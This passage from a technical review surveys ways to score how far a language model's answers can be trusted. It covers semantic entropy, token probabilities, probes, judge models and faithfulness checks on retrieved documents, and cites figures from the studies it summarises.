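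These figures may be unreliable. Bera and colleagues labelled an answer correct if its embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, was similar enough to that of a reference answer. This method could label "opened in 1911" correct when the reference answer is "opened in 1901", because their embeddings are very similar. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.281 for one of its entropy measures. Reversing that measure would raise its AUROC to 0.719, well above the 0.595 reported for semantic entropy alone, which suggests that something is wrong with the measure or the labels.

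### Asking a second model

A mistake that one model makes consistently may not be shared by another model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers that it repeats every time, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong. Semantic entropy is zero for all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5. A possible remedy is to draw samples from a second model and check whether they agree with the first model's answer. Suppose the second model gives the same answer in 600 of the 800 right cases and 20 of the 200 wrong ones. If a system shows only the answers on which both models agree, the error rate falls from 20% to about 3% (20 out of 620), and the AUROC of this pass-or-fail score is 0.825.

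The drawback is that the system withholds 200 right answers because the second model didn't produce them. These numbers are invented, except for the overlap, which is set close to 9.6%. That figure comes from one pair of models. Two models that learned the same popular misconception would still agree on the same wrong answer.

*Too Consistent to Detect* has the second model read the first model's answer instead of generating its own, and trains a probe on the resulting activations. Adding this probe substantially improved the detection of consistent errors, even when the second model had only 3 billion parameters. The method requires answers marked right or wrong for training and access to the second model's internals, whereas comparing sampled answers requires neither.

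A second model's token probabilities seem to be a poor substitute for the original model's own. When Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's passages with probabilities from LLaMA-30B, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.356, compared with 0.578 for GPT-3's own probabilities. They think this is because models differ in style, so one model can give a low probability to another's ordinary phrasing. Comparing answers by meaning should avoid that problem.

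### Questions with many correct answers

Sampling agreement can also make good answers look bad. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 samples, 12 are ibuprofen, 6 are acetaminophen and 2 are wrong. If the two wrong answers match, the split is again 6/3/1, with the same entropy of 0.898 nats. But 90% of these answers are correct, compared with 60% in the bridge example.

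Wang and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each, to measure the effect. Many ask for one person who won a given award between two given years. Widening that range adds correct answers without changing the form of the question.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. "Agreement" is the average confidence that Wang and colleagues computed from how far the samples agreed.

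| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

Agreement is close to accuracy when a question has one correct answer, but 26 percentage points below it when there are six. Between one and six correct answers, agreement fell more for the larger of the two Llama models (15.4 points for the 70B model and 5.6 for the 8B), apparently because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates among them.

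The scores rank answers less well when questions of all four types are mixed, because a low score can then mean either that the model doesn't know the answer or that the question has several good answers. AUROC fell from 0.789 on questions with one correct answer to 0.725 on the full mixture for semantic entropy, and from 0.802 to 0.753 for agreement.

Wang and colleagues propose adding up the token-based probabilities of all the sampled answers. The total is high when a model has learned the names of six prizewinners and gives each a large probability, but low when it spreads its probability over hundreds of names, even if all the sampled answers are different. This method gave an AUROC of 0.767 on the mixture and 0.805 on single-answer questions.

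The method needs token probabilities as well as the sampled text. Adding up each group's share of the samples instead always gives 1, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Counting only groups above a minimum share raised the AUROC to 0.730, which was still worse than plain agreement. Even with token probabilities, the total doesn't show whether a model's answers are split between two correct ones or between a right year and a wrong one.

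### Long answers with a false claim

A single false sentence barely affects the score of a whole passage. If SelfCheckGPT gives one of eight sentences a score of 1 and the rest 0, the passage scores 0.125. A user who needs to find the mistake has to look at the sentence scores.

Finding isolated mistakes is also harder than spotting text that is wrong throughout. Manakul and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the flagged sentences include most of the wrong ones and few others. Random flagging gets a value equal to the share of wrong sentences. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.934 at finding errors of any kind in all the passages, against 0.730 for random flagging. At finding entirely wrong sentences in passages that were not wholly invented, it scored 0.532 against 0.297, which is clearly better than chance but still leaves many missed errors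 or false alarms.

A single sentence may contain both a correct birthplace and a wrong birth year, so Farquhar and colleagues scored individual claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the method computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They used questions rather than generating the biography again because a new version might leave out the claim, for example by describing the person's family where the original described a career.

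This claim-level score had a higher AUROC than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. However, P(True) left slightly fewer errors among the remaining claims after the system withheld the most doubtful 20%. With only 150 claims, differences this small may be due to chance.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that errors in long answers tend to come in runs. In Qwen3-8B's answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one. Claude labeled each claim by searching the web, and no human checked a sample of the labels.

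Chakrabarti then computed claim-level semantic entropy for the unsupported claims of four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in a run. For the 8B model, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones, so the score gave a weaker signal for most of the errors.

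Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model's uncertainty fades once it has committed to a false claim. The scoring method suggests another possibility, because it uses 25 complete new answers to the original prompt, which don't build on the false claim. A smaller model sorts these answers by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither, and the score is the entropy over those three groups.

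Suppose a biography falsely says that a chemist studied in Leeds and then invents a supervisor for her there. Answers that place her elsewhere are unlikely to mention that supervisor. If all 25 answers neither support nor contradict the claim about the supervisor, they form a single group and the entropy is 0. SelfCheckGPT checks whether each sample supports the sentence, so it should get 25 "no" replies and produce the highest possible hallucination score. The drop may therefore be partly a flaw of this version of semantic entropy, not of sampling in general. Chakrabarti didn't compare the two detectors on these claims and reported the entropy only for unsupported claims, so the result doesn't show how well the score separates them from supported ones.

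### Samples, temperature and cost

More samples give a better estimate of how the model's answers spread, but each added sample helps less. SelfCheckGPT's correlation with human ratings was 0.765 with 4 samples and 0.783 with 20. Small samples often miss minority answers. If a model gives the same answer 90% of the time, all samples will agree in 66% of cases with 4 samples, 35% with 10 and 12% with 20.

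The spread also depends on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the draws are. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ comes up with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the samples follow the model's probabilities. As $T$ approaches 0, the most likely token is always chosen, so all the samples agree and the score carries no information. For a one-token answer with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.594 nats, although the model has not changed. A cut-off chosen at one temperature will therefore be wrong at another. The ranking of answers may be less affected, since Farquhar and colleagues, who sampled at temperature 1, report that their method was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling.

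In the *Nature* study's design, semantic entropy requires ten extra answers per question, plus entailment checks to group them. Grouping takes 18 checks if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ. SelfCheckGPT's best version requires more computation. For a passage of eight sentences, it needs 20 more passages and 160 yes-or-no judgements. Manakul and colleagues suggest using a small entailment model as the judge to reduce computation, though this lowers the correlation from 0.783 to 0.741.

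BEACON reached an AUROC of 0.812 over all its question sets with 28 to 30 generations per question, while a version with five calls reached 0.780. Training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations also saves computation, because only the training stage requires repeated sampling.

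## Token probabilities and internal states

Comparing repeated answers requires the model to answer each question several times. But even for a single answer, the model computes a probability for every token and thousands of internal numbers. If the user has access to these, a score based on them adds almost no computation.

### From token probabilities to one number

*Token confidence* scores combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. The simplest is the *sequence likelihood*, which multiplies them. Dividing the log of this product by the number of tokens $T$ gives the *length-normalized likelihood*, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

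$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad P_{\text{norm}} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr)^{1/T} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\Bigr)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, given the question $x$ and the tokens before it. *Perplexity* is $1/P_{\text{norm}}$, so low perplexity means high confidence.

Suppose a model answers the question about the bridge with "In 1901", and the tokens "In", "19" and "01" have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The sequence likelihood is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, the length-normalized likelihood is 0.36^(1/3) ≈ 0.71, and the perplexity is about 1.41. The token "In" lowers the score most, although it has nothing to do with the year.

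Sequence likelihood can understate the probability a model gives to an answer, because the model divides that probability among different wordings. It might give 0.36 to "In 1901", 0.34 to "1901" and 0.12 to "It opened in 1901". These add up to 0.82 for the year 1901, but no single wording scores above 0.36. On another question, the model might give 0.40 to "1911" and spread the rest over other years. That answer gets a higher sequence likelihood, although the model gives 1911 less than half the probability it gave 1901.

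*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* gives "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" as an example of one answer worded in two ways. The paper found good calibration when the prompt listed the possible answers with letters, so that the model only had to choose a letter. Semantic entropy instead adds up the probabilities of sampled answers that share a meaning.

### How length distorts the score

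Each extra token multiplies the sequence likelihood by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12. Length normalization gives both answers 0.9.

But normalization can create the opposite bias. Suppose the model gives the year, a single token, a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99. The normalized score is 0.66 for an answer of three tokens and 0.93 for an answer of twenty. The model is equally unsure about the year in both answers, but the longer one scores higher because its average includes more high-probability tokens.

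In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found both biases in Llama 3.1 8B. Its longer outputs appeared less certain when measured by sequence likelihood and more certain when measured by perplexity. In translation, quality hardly changed with length, so neither trend reflected differences in quality.

Vashurin and colleagues correct for length by fitting a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the answer's length, then subtracting the prediction. For translation, this requires no marked answers. In mathematics, longer solutions are wrong more often, so removing the whole trend would discard useful information. They therefore fit a second line to marked answers to restore the useful part.

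Another approach is to track the most uncertain token. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) use the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token, which is high when many continuations are plausible. They take the average and the maximum over the answer, convert each to its rank among token entropies from correct answers, and combine the two ranks. In their tests on ten models and eight question sets, this score did about as well as methods that sample several answers. Because the score includes the maximum, an uncertain token, such as a year, affects it even in a long sentence. However, longer answers are more likely to contain a high-entropy token, so the maximum is sensitive to length.

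ROUGE-L's bias against long correct answers also distorts the tests of these scores. Suppose the reference answer is "1901" and the model answers "The bridge opened in 1901". Only one of the answer's five words is in the reference, so precision is 0.2, recall is 1, and the usual ROUGE-L score, their harmonic mean, is 0.33. The answer is marked correct at a threshold of 0.3 and wrong at 0.5, while "1901" alone scores 1. Sequence likelihood also favours the shorter answer, so it matches the mistaken label.

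Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* by using answer length as a trust score. Length alone was competitive with real methods when labels were based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last when judge models supplied the labels. The judge models also agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers, each marked by four people. Santilli and colleagues prove that labelling errors unrelated to a score don't favour any method, although they can pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Errors can change which method appears to be best if they and the score both depend on the same thing, such as length.

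### P(True), a self-report read as a probability

P(True) avoids the problem of wording by using a question with only two possible answers. The prompt in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* contains the question and the model's proposed answer, followed by a choice between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability the model gives to "(A)". If other tokens get some of the probability, a program can rescale the two options' probabilities to add up to 1. With 0.56 on "(A)" and 0.14 on "(B)", P(True) becomes 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.8.

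Like a self-report, P(True) depends on the model's judgement of its own answer, but the model doesn't have to express that judgement as a number. If a model always outputs its most probable word, it answers "True" whether it gives that word a probability of 0.6 or 0.99, so only someone with access to the probabilities can see the difference.

Researchers disagree on whether P(True) counts as self-reported confidence. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call a version with "yes" and "no" "Self-Reported Confidence". DINCO, which compares a model's confidence in several alternatives, also used the probability of "Yes" in a paper about verbalized confidence. A finding that self-reports work well may therefore depend on probabilities that a chat user never sees, and may not apply to a model that replies "90% sure".

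Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated in the 2022 tests and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right from wrong answers. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones. One possible reason is that a model's own errors are the ones it rates as plausible.

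### Probes

A *probe* skips the model's words and probabilities and uses its activations. At each layer of the network, every token has its own list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. A typical probe takes the list for the last token of the answer, because by then the network has processed the question and the whole answer. Call this list $h$. The simplest probe computes

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

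where $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. To train it, a developer collects many answers, has each one marked right or wrong, and finds the weights that best predict the marks. The language model itself stays the same.

Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, an early method of this kind, in 2023. It trains a classifier on a language model's activations for sentences labeled true or false. *CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared SAPLMA with other scores on three 7-billion-parameter models and four question sets. SAPLMA's AUROC averaged 0.80 over the twelve combinations, against 0.66 for semantic entropy, 0.57 for perplexity and 0.56 for P(True).

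The comparison behind this large lead has weaknesses. Kong and colleagues ran these methods as baselines for their own, and several baseline figures are identical to four decimal places on two different question sets, which looks like a copying error. In the *Nature* study, by contrast, semantic entropy beat a probe. A probe's performance depends heavily on how many marked answers it trains on and how closely the training questions resemble the test questions.

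Training a *semantic-entropy probe* doesn't require answers marked as correct or incorrect. The developer samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and trains the probe to predict from the model's activations whether that entropy is high or low. But like semantic entropy itself, the probe misses errors that the model makes consistently, because these get the same low-entropy label as consistent correct answers.

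All the scores in the table below are reference-free in use, but some of them need marked answers beforehand.

| Score | What it uses | Marked answers needed to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood, perplexity | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True), no solved examples | Probability of "True" | None |
| P(True), 20 solved examples | Probability of "True" | Enough for the prompt |
| Villani and colleagues' entropy score | Token entropies | A set of correct answers, or none if errors are rare |
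| Semantic-entropy probe | Activations | None |
| SAPLMA and similar probes | Activations | Right and wrong answers |

Villani and colleagues' exception works because a few wrong answers barely change the overall distribution of token entropies. However, a user can't confirm that errors are rare without grading some answers.

### Transfer to new subjects and models

A probe trained on trivia questions may learn which trivia is hard instead of a general sign of error. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested this with a classifier for P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The classifier reads the last token of the question, before the model has answered. Its training target for each question was the share of correct answers among 30 that the model generated. Training adjusted the whole 52-billion-parameter model, so this method is more powerful than an ordinary probe.

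| AUROC of P(IK) | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | 0.606 | 0.853 |

The version in the right-hand column was trained on four tasks, all those listed except GSM8K. Training on trivia alone transferred very well to arithmetic, perhaps because difficult sums are easy to recognize, but only weakly to LAMBADA. GSM8K is the best test of wider training because neither version trained on it. Training on four tasks instead of trivia alone raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752. Calibration transferred less well than ranking. On LAMBADA, the version trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly everything, including questions that the model could answer.

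A probe built for one model generally won't work on another without retraining, because the two models can have different numbers of activations and encode information differently. In the 2022 study, two models each learned to predict which questions the other could answer. Each predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's. Much of what P(IK) learns may therefore be how hard a question is for models in general.

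### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that in an idealized setting it is usually impossible to train an error detector only on true statements, such as those in a reliable encyclopedia. Such a detector would be useful because marking errors takes work.

Their setting has a countable list of candidate "worlds", each a set of statements that would be true in it. One of them, $K$, is the real world, but the detector isn't given which. $G$ is the set of all statements that the language model can produce, and the model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$. An adversary shows the detector true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but must eventually show every statement in $K$. The detector can also check whether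 a given statement belongs to $G$ or to any candidate world. After each step, it predicts whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its predictions are correct.

An example shows how this can fail. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model can produce every one of them. Suppose also that either all of them are true or only the first $n$ are, for some unknown $n$.

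1. The adversary shows statement 1 repeatedly. If that is the only true statement, the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually say so.
2. Once it has, the adversary shows statement 2 repeatedly, until the detector again reports a hallucination. It then moves on to statement 3, and so on.
3. In the end, the adversary has shown every statement, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates. But the detector has reported a hallucination infinitely many times, so it has failed.

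Karbasi and colleagues' first theorem is that detection is possible exactly when a learner could work out from the same true statements which world is real. Dana Angluin's condition for this is that every candidate world must contain a finite set of statements that doesn't fit inside any smaller candidate world. This rules out many natural collections. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that even the regular languages, which a machine with finite memory can recognize, don't satisfy Angluin's condition.

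One of Karbasi and colleagues' examples is mistaken, though this doesn't affect the theorem. They claim that detection is impossible when the candidate worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But the smallest number shown so far will eventually identify the right world. If the true statements are the even numbers, for example, 2 must appear at some point.

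In the second theorem, the adversary's training data must include every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it sees a statement labelled false that the model can produce. If such a statement exists, the detector will eventually see it, and if none exists, the detector never raises a false alarm. This works for every countable collection.

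Karbasi and colleagues' conclusion that detection requires labelled errors holds in their setting, but it doesn't follow for practical trust scores. Their theorem concerns a detector that must give a verdict on everything a model can produce and make no mistakes after some point, even when the examples arrive in the worst-case order. It doesn't rule out a score that ranks single answers with an AUROC of 0.8. The detector also has no access to token probabilities, activations or the frequency of repeated answers, which are what label-free scores use. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes later work in which extra information, in the form of traces of the computation that recognizes the language, makes identification possible for much broader classes.

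The positive theorem is no more practical, because its detector can flag an error only after that exact error has appeared in the labelled data. A useful probe has to detect errors that nobody has labelled.

### After a long chain of reasoning

Many newer models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose the reasoning ends with "so the bridge opened in 1911". The final answer, "1911", then has a probability close to 1 because it repeats what the model has just written. The probability shows that the answer follows from the reasoning, but the reasoning may be wrong.

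Welch and colleagues measured this effect in models that answer questions about images. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if withholding the lowest-scoring answers is no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 if the score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems.

| Prediction rejection ratio | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
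|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood of the answer | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Probability of "yes, correct" | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| Accuracy of a single answer | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |

As accuracy rose, the answer's sequence likelihood became almost useless, while agreement among repeated answers became much more informative. Each repeated answer has its own chain of reasoning, so uncertainty that has disappeared by the end of one chain can still show up as disagreement among the answers.

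To test the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 questions from another image set on which the predicted answer appeared in the reasoning. They masked every mention of the answer and recomputed its probability. The ratio for sequence likelihood rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that earlier mentions of the answer inflate its probability. The ratio fell less on the expert-level questions of MMMU-Pro, where the version trained to reason scored 0.357, compared with 0.450 for the version that didn't reason.

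Including the reasoning tokens in the score doesn't solve the problem. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on text-only competition mathematics. The length-normalized likelihood of the whole response had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 39.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE was 43.6% on a set where the model's accuracy was 76.1% and 42.4% on one where it was 9.1%. If the score were consistently high, the ECE should be much larger on the harder set. The most likely explanation is that the test used about equal numbers of right and wrong responses, in which case the ECE in normal use could be quite different.

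The same study examined a method that multiplies the probabilities of only the reasoning tokens that seem most relevant to the answer. Replacing these probabilities with a single constant, so that the score depended only on the number of tokens selected, generally improved calibration. The probabilities themselves were therefore contributing little to calibration.

The researchers' alternative counts the tokens at which two models strongly disagree about what should come next. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each such token, to a minimum of 0.05, so four disagreements give 0.59. The method reduced the average ECE to 13.0%. It requires a second model and a few marked problems to set the threshold for disagreement.

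Length can distort token-confidence scores too. DeepConf, a method for choosing among several chains of reasoning, averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each chain by its lowest average. Mallappa (2026) tested this score in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, using 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems. On the competition problems, its AUROC for telling right chains from wrong ones on the same problem was 0.585, while preferring shorter chains gave 0.715. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, its AUROC was 0.486, which is no better than chance.

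The reason is that a longer chain gives the average more chances to drift down. When Mallappa extended the scored part of a chain from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest average fell by 0.74. When the same tokens were shuffled, which removes slow drifts, it fell by only 0.15. The study used one small model (1.5 billion parameters), and only 31 of the competition problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Larger models may behave differently, but any test of token confidence on reasoning should include chain length as a baseline.

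## Judge models, evidence checks and combined scores

Many commercial models don't give users token probabilities or activations. A judge model needs only text, so anyone who can call a language model can use a judge, often with a single call per answer.

### How a grade becomes a score

The prompt for a reference-free judge contains the question, the answer and instructions, which may define each grade. If the answering system worked from documents, the prompt may include those too. The judge then gives a grade, such as "correct" or "incorrect", or a number. In *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG*, Goh, Auner and colleagues (2024) had a model explain its reasoning and then rate its confidence in an answer from 1 to 5.

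The formula $(g-1)/4$ converts a rating $g$ on this scale to a trust score between 0 and 1, so a 4 becomes 0.75. This score is not necessarily calibrated.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found two problems with such ratings. A judge can give the same answer different ratings on different runs, and its ratings bunch near the top of the scale, so many answers tie. One remedy is to average over the probabilities that the judge gives to the possible ratings:

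$$\bar g = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, P(k)$$

Suppose the judge assigns one answer a probability of 0.9 for a rating of 5 and 0.1 for a 4, and another answer 0.6 for a 5 and 0.4 for a 3. A judge that always outputs its most probable rating gives both answers a 5, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.9 and 4.2. Computing these averages requires token probabilities only from the judge, so a user could grade a closed model's answers with an open model.

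### Judges that can't answer the question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a judge's grades depend on whether it can answer the question itself. Six models each answered 160 new questions about business and finance and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 answers, using human-written solutions.

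Five of the models then graded the answers as correct or incorrect, using the majority vote of five runs for each grade. Krumdick and colleagues changed only the reference answer in the prompt. They also split the questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly. The table shows each judge's agreement with the analysts (Cohen's kappa).

| Judge | Had answered correctly: no reference | Had answered correctly: human reference | Had answered wrongly: no reference | Had answered wrongly: human reference |
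|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges agreed with the analysts much less on questions that the judges themselves had got wrong. Phi-4's agreement on these was barely above chance. The fifth judge, Yi, did poorly whether or not it had got the question right. Asking a judge to write its own reference first didn't solve the problem. On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, this raised its kappa only from 0.21 to 0.24, presumably because its references were wrong too.

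For example, one MT-Bench question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but the benchmark's reference answer, which GPT-4 wrote, contains a sign error and gives 0. A judge that makes the same error while checking will reject the correct answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 MT-Bench references were wrong or inconsistent.

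The missing reference had a larger effect than the choice of judge. Over all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o with no reference had 0.48. With synthetic references, GPT-4o scored lower than Qwen with human references when grading single answers (0.52 against 0.63), but higher when choosing the better of two answers (0.64 against 0.56). The paper's abstract claims that a weak judge with good references beats a strong judge with synthetic ones, which was true only for single answers.

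These judges are old, and a newer model would fail fewer of the 200 questions. But people also use newer models for harder questions, and a judge without a reference is likely to be least reliable on the questions that are hard for it. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026), a more recent study covering three languages, describes the usual error, which is scoring answers too high.

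### Grading one's own answers

The judge is often the model that wrote the answer. Its grade is then close to self-reported confidence, since the model is assessing its own answer in a separate call. That call may give the model room to reason, but it adds no new source of knowledge.

Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own than when they came from other models. The gap was especially large when the prompt contained no reference answer or one that the judge had written. Some of the gap may come from errors in what the judge has learned rather than from favouritism. A model that has wrongly learned that a bridge opened in 1911 will give that answer and then approve it, and it would approve the same answer from any other source.

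*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which judges recognized and favoured their own writing, and later research that linked this preference to the text's familiarity as well as the model family that wrote it. If familiarity is the cause, a judge from another company may have a similar bias towards text that resembles its own.

A separate judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language-model judges with a decision model called Jev. On the 92 verdicts that one version of Jev got wrong on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, the three judges repeated its error 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across the paper's datasets, the median of the three judges' grades also matched Jev's grade on 82 of its 84 confident errors.

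Suppose a trust score requires two judges to pass an answer, and each judge passes 30% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both judges pass 9% of wrong answers. If the second judge passes 56% of the wrong answers that the first one passed, both pass about 17%. Requiring both judges still catches more wrong answers than using one, but nearly twice as many get through as with independent errors.

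Running one judge several times doesn't reveal shared errors either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study of two small judges whose grades were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

### Giving the judge a document

Many systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and the model answers from the passages the program finds. A judge model can check whether those passages support the answer.

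*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a judge needed to see the source passages to catch an error. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the passages didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When the judge also received the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

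Kumar and colleagues tested three judge models on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims paired with source texts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it passes. Random guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, so paying for a better judge did not make up for the missing text.

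The labels partly explain this large difference. An item is labelled faulty if its source doesn't support it, and a judge without the source can only guess whether it does. So the result doesn't show that such a judge is nearly useless at detecting false statements.

Giving the judge a plausible but unrelated document of the same length as the source raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it found with all of it.

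### Faithfulness checkers

Some companies train models specifically for this task. Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) takes the document as a premise and the answer as a hypothesis and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 0.8 is supposed to mean an 80% probability that the answer is consistent with the document. Lynx, from Patronus AI, is a version of Llama 3 trained on marked answers. It writes out its reasoning before returning "pass" or "fail".

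RAGAS, a set of tools for evaluating RAG systems, uses a general language model to score faithfulness claim by claim:

$$F = \frac{\text{number of claims that the document supports}}{\text{number of claims in the answer}}$$

If the document supports three of the four claims in an answer, $F$ is 0.75. Scoring can fail before any claims are checked. Goh and colleagues found that RAGAS returned no faithfulness score for 83.5% of the answers in FinanceBench, a set of questions about company accounts, and for 58.9% in DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic on Wikipedia passages. RAGAS works better on complete sentences, and many FinanceBench answers are single numbers. Using a different language model and adding a full stop to each answer nearly eliminated the failures, but these changes hardly improved error detection on FinanceBench.

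A small model can work as a checker. Kumar and colleagues used a small entailment model to match each claim with evidence in the source. It found 92.7% of the errors in grounded text and raised a quarter fewer false alarms than a language-model judge that also had the source, which found 91.5%. But it was barely better than chance on summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 0.522, because summaries paraphrase their sources.

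### When the document is wrong or silent

Suppose a system retrieves the misprinted bridge leaflet, which gives 1911 instead of 1901 and doesn't mention that the bridge replaced a wooden footbridge.

| Answer | True? | The leaflet | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1911. | No | Supports it | 1 |
| It opened in 1901. | Yes | Contradicts it | 0 |
| It replaced a wooden footbridge. | Yes | Doesn't mention it | 0 |
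| It opened in 1911 and replaced a wooden footbridge. | Partly | Supports the first claim | 0.5 |

The first answer is perfectly faithful even though it is false. The second and third answers are true and get the lowest possible score. In the last row, the entire score comes from the false claim.

RAGAS treats contradicted and unmentioned claims alike. The hallucination metric in DeepEval, another set of evaluation tools, measures how far an answer contradicts the document, so the answer about the footbridge should do well on it. TrustScore's evidence check also ranks an answer that the evidence doesn't mention above one that it contradicts. The right choice depends on the use. An airline may want to block any statement about refunds that its policy doesn't contain, but the same rule would needlessly withhold a correct answer from someone curious about the bridge.

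A judge model may have learned in training that the leaflet is wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned. This is a fault when the judge's job is to apply the reference. But if a judge overrode the leaflet in the same way and rejected 1911, its grade would measure truth better and faithfulness worse.

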